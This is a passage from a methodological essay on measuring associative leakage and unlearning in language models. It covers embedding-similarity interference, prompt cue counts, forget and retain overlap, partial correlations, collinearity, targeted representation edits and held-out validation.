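Similarity between two embeddings, usually measured by their cosine, can produce interference without any link between the concepts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a model the countries of 10,000 invented places and measured how many real facts it forgot. The place names fell into four groups, ranging from random codes to recombined parts of real names, such as *Bergadena* from Bergamo and Pasadena.

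| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mostly code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Partly code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Every group had the same number of new facts, so the amount of training can't explain the difference. With a million facts, the fall was as much as 39 points for recombined names but no more than 4 for codes. Nothing in the training linked Bergadena to Milan, but learning that Bergadena is in Greece could make the model place Milan there too. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a matrix like the one that stored *mane* and *stripes*, in which a new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to the overlap between their subjects. An experiment on breadth should therefore assign invented names to the groups at random.

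#### The number of cues in the prompt

A longer list of names activates more associations, but it also makes a question easier to answer. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, the revised version of the Harry Potter study, give an example in which new framings raised a prompt's entanglement score from 1.37 to 71.2 and recall from 0% to 23.3%. By their formula, each mention of an entity adds at most 1 to the score. Unless they calculated this example differently, the new prompt must have mentioned people, places or things at least 72 times, so it differed from the original in more than tone.

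A researcher should record the prompt's length, the number of names in it, and how many of those names are linked to the answer. If the study adds true cues to a question, the researcher can measure the effect of extra names alone with a matched prompt that contains the same number of unrelated names.

#### Overlap between forget and retain sets

Training on a retain set that contains something close to a removed fact may restore that fact. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) measures overlap by finding, for each paper in the forget set, the most similar question about any other paper in the retain set. The average similarity was about 0.53, and no paper reached the threshold of 0.8. This measure can miss two differently worded questions about the same person, so counting shared names is also useful.

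Overlap can also cause bad answers when a model has learned to avoid certain words. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark built around overlap, checks for this by replacing one wrong option in a general multiple-choice question with a term from the forget set. Accuracy held up after most unlearning methods but fell sharply after RMU. Lost facts can't explain this drop, because the questions don't depend on them.

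### A partial correlation

A partial correlation estimates how closely two things are related once a third is held constant. For breadth (B), leakage (L) and frequency (F), it is

r_BL·F = (r_BL − r_BF × r_FL) / √((1 − r_BF²)(1 − r_FL²))

Suppose, with invented figures, that breadth correlates at 0.45 with leakage, frequency correlates at 0.50 with leakage, and the two correlate at 0.80 with each other. Then

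r_BL·F = (0.45 − 0.80 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.64)(1 − 0.25)) = 0.05 / 0.52 ≈ 0.10

If breadth had no effect of its own, it would still have a correlation of 0.40 with leakage because of its connection with frequency. Only the remaining 0.05 is evidence of a separate effect. A study would need about 850 subjects to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation this small.

The calculation also assumes the frequency count is accurate. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that controlling for a badly measured rival explanation very often produces false positives. Suppose breadth has no effect, and true frequency correlates at 0.60 with leakage and 0.80 with breadth. With a perfect count, the partial correlation for breadth is 0. If the count correlates at only 0.80 with true frequency, the partial correlation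 rises to 0.26, which would be statistically significant with 100 subjects. Researchers therefore have to include an estimate of the count's error in the analysis, or set the frequency themselves.

#### When two predictors are nearly identical

Regression separates two predictors by using the cases in which they differ. If breadth and frequency correlate at 0.98, there are almost no such cases. Suppose leakage correlates at 0.50 with frequency and at 0.48 with breadth. The regression then gives frequency a weight of 0.75 and breadth a weight of −0.25, as if breadth prevented leakage. Swapping the two correlations would swap the weights, and a difference of 0.02 between them could easily be due to chance.

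This is a problem for the claim by Shah and colleagues that their main score is the only one of nine measures that predicts recall independently of the others. They also report that the other eight are highly collinear with it, so it is hard to tell from the data which of them matters. Adding more subjects of the same kind helps only slowly. At a correlation of 0.97, the uncertainty in each weight is about four times as large as with unrelated predictors, so matching that precision takes about 17 times as many subjects. Choosing subjects for whom the predictors diverge needs far fewer.

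### Intervening on enrichment

Even a clear partial correlation could come from another cause that nobody measured. An intervention changes enrichment directly, but it has to be selective. Kukreja and colleagues cancelled all the early MLP updates at the subject, and the right answer's score fell by 3.1 to 5.5, enough to make it at least 20 times less likely relative to a competitor whose score stayed the same. A fall in leakage after such a drastic edit would be weak evidence for associative spread.

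For "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", a narrower intervention would go like this:

1. Find the directions in the representation of *koalas* that support *eucalyptus*, *Australia* and its other associations.
2. Remove these directions after the layers that enrich the word, and leave the rest of the representation alone.
3. Check that breadth has fallen in later layers too, since models often have backup routes to a fact, and that the model still treats koalas as animals.
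4. Compare the Leak-Rate with its value after removing random directions of the same size, and after making the same edit at an unimportant word such as *He*.

Editing a model's representations can itself affect the measurement. In one experiment in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026), replacing a subject's representations seemed to strengthen a second route to the answer. But the replacement raised the measure just as much without the other half of the experiment, so the replacement itself caused the increase.

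Copying is another possible explanation at this stage. Kukreja and colleagues found attention heads that carry a word's identity from an irrelevant sentence to the end of the prompt. The output direction for *koalas* may already be close to that for *eucalyptus*, so copying the word could cause leakage even without enrichment. Stopping about ten heads per model from attending to the irrelevant text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost when that text was included. A good experiment would block copying and enrichment separately.

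The theory predicts that leakage falls as breadth falls. If the edit halves breadth but the Leak-Rate stays at 75%, and the sample is large enough to rule out a fall of more than two percentage points, that would be strong evidence against enrichment as the cause of leakage, especially if blocking the copying heads did reduce leakage. For unlearning, the invented people in groups B and C provide the intervention. If facts about people with 16 facts are no easier to remove than facts about people with four, the fan prediction fails.

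### Testing on new subjects and models

The final test should use subjects, topics and models that played no part in choosing the layer, the word lists or the rivals. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), for example, fixed its analysis on 36 subjects before examining 24 others. The effect of changing certain directions in the model carried over to the new subjects, but the directions failed a comparison with others fitted to shuffled labels, so the explanation for the effect was still in doubt.

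A researcher can easily run the same check on breadth by shuffling the breadth scores among subjects of similar frequency and testing whether the real scores predict leakage better than the shuffled ones. The real scores should also improve the predictions of a statistical model that already includes all four rival explanations.

Some problems are visible from a study's methods section:

- **The sample contains only extreme cases.** If breadth and leakage correlate at 0.30 across all subjects, a sample of just the top and bottom tenth by breadth will show about 0.49.
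- **The researchers picked the most harmful prompts.** Kukreja and colleagues normally used the irrelevant sentence that did the most damage to each question. They also tried random sentences, and found the same pattern inside the models but less damage.
- **The judge rewards related words.** An embedding method could have scored Gemini's comments on the horse prompt as leakage.
- **Any result would have fitted.** If breadth can protect a fact or expose it, depending on an explanation that came after the data, the study has not tested the theory.
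- **The study treats a weak test as a refutation.** With 50 subjects, a correlation of 0.10 is indistinguishable from zero, so finding nothing says little about whether breadth matters.
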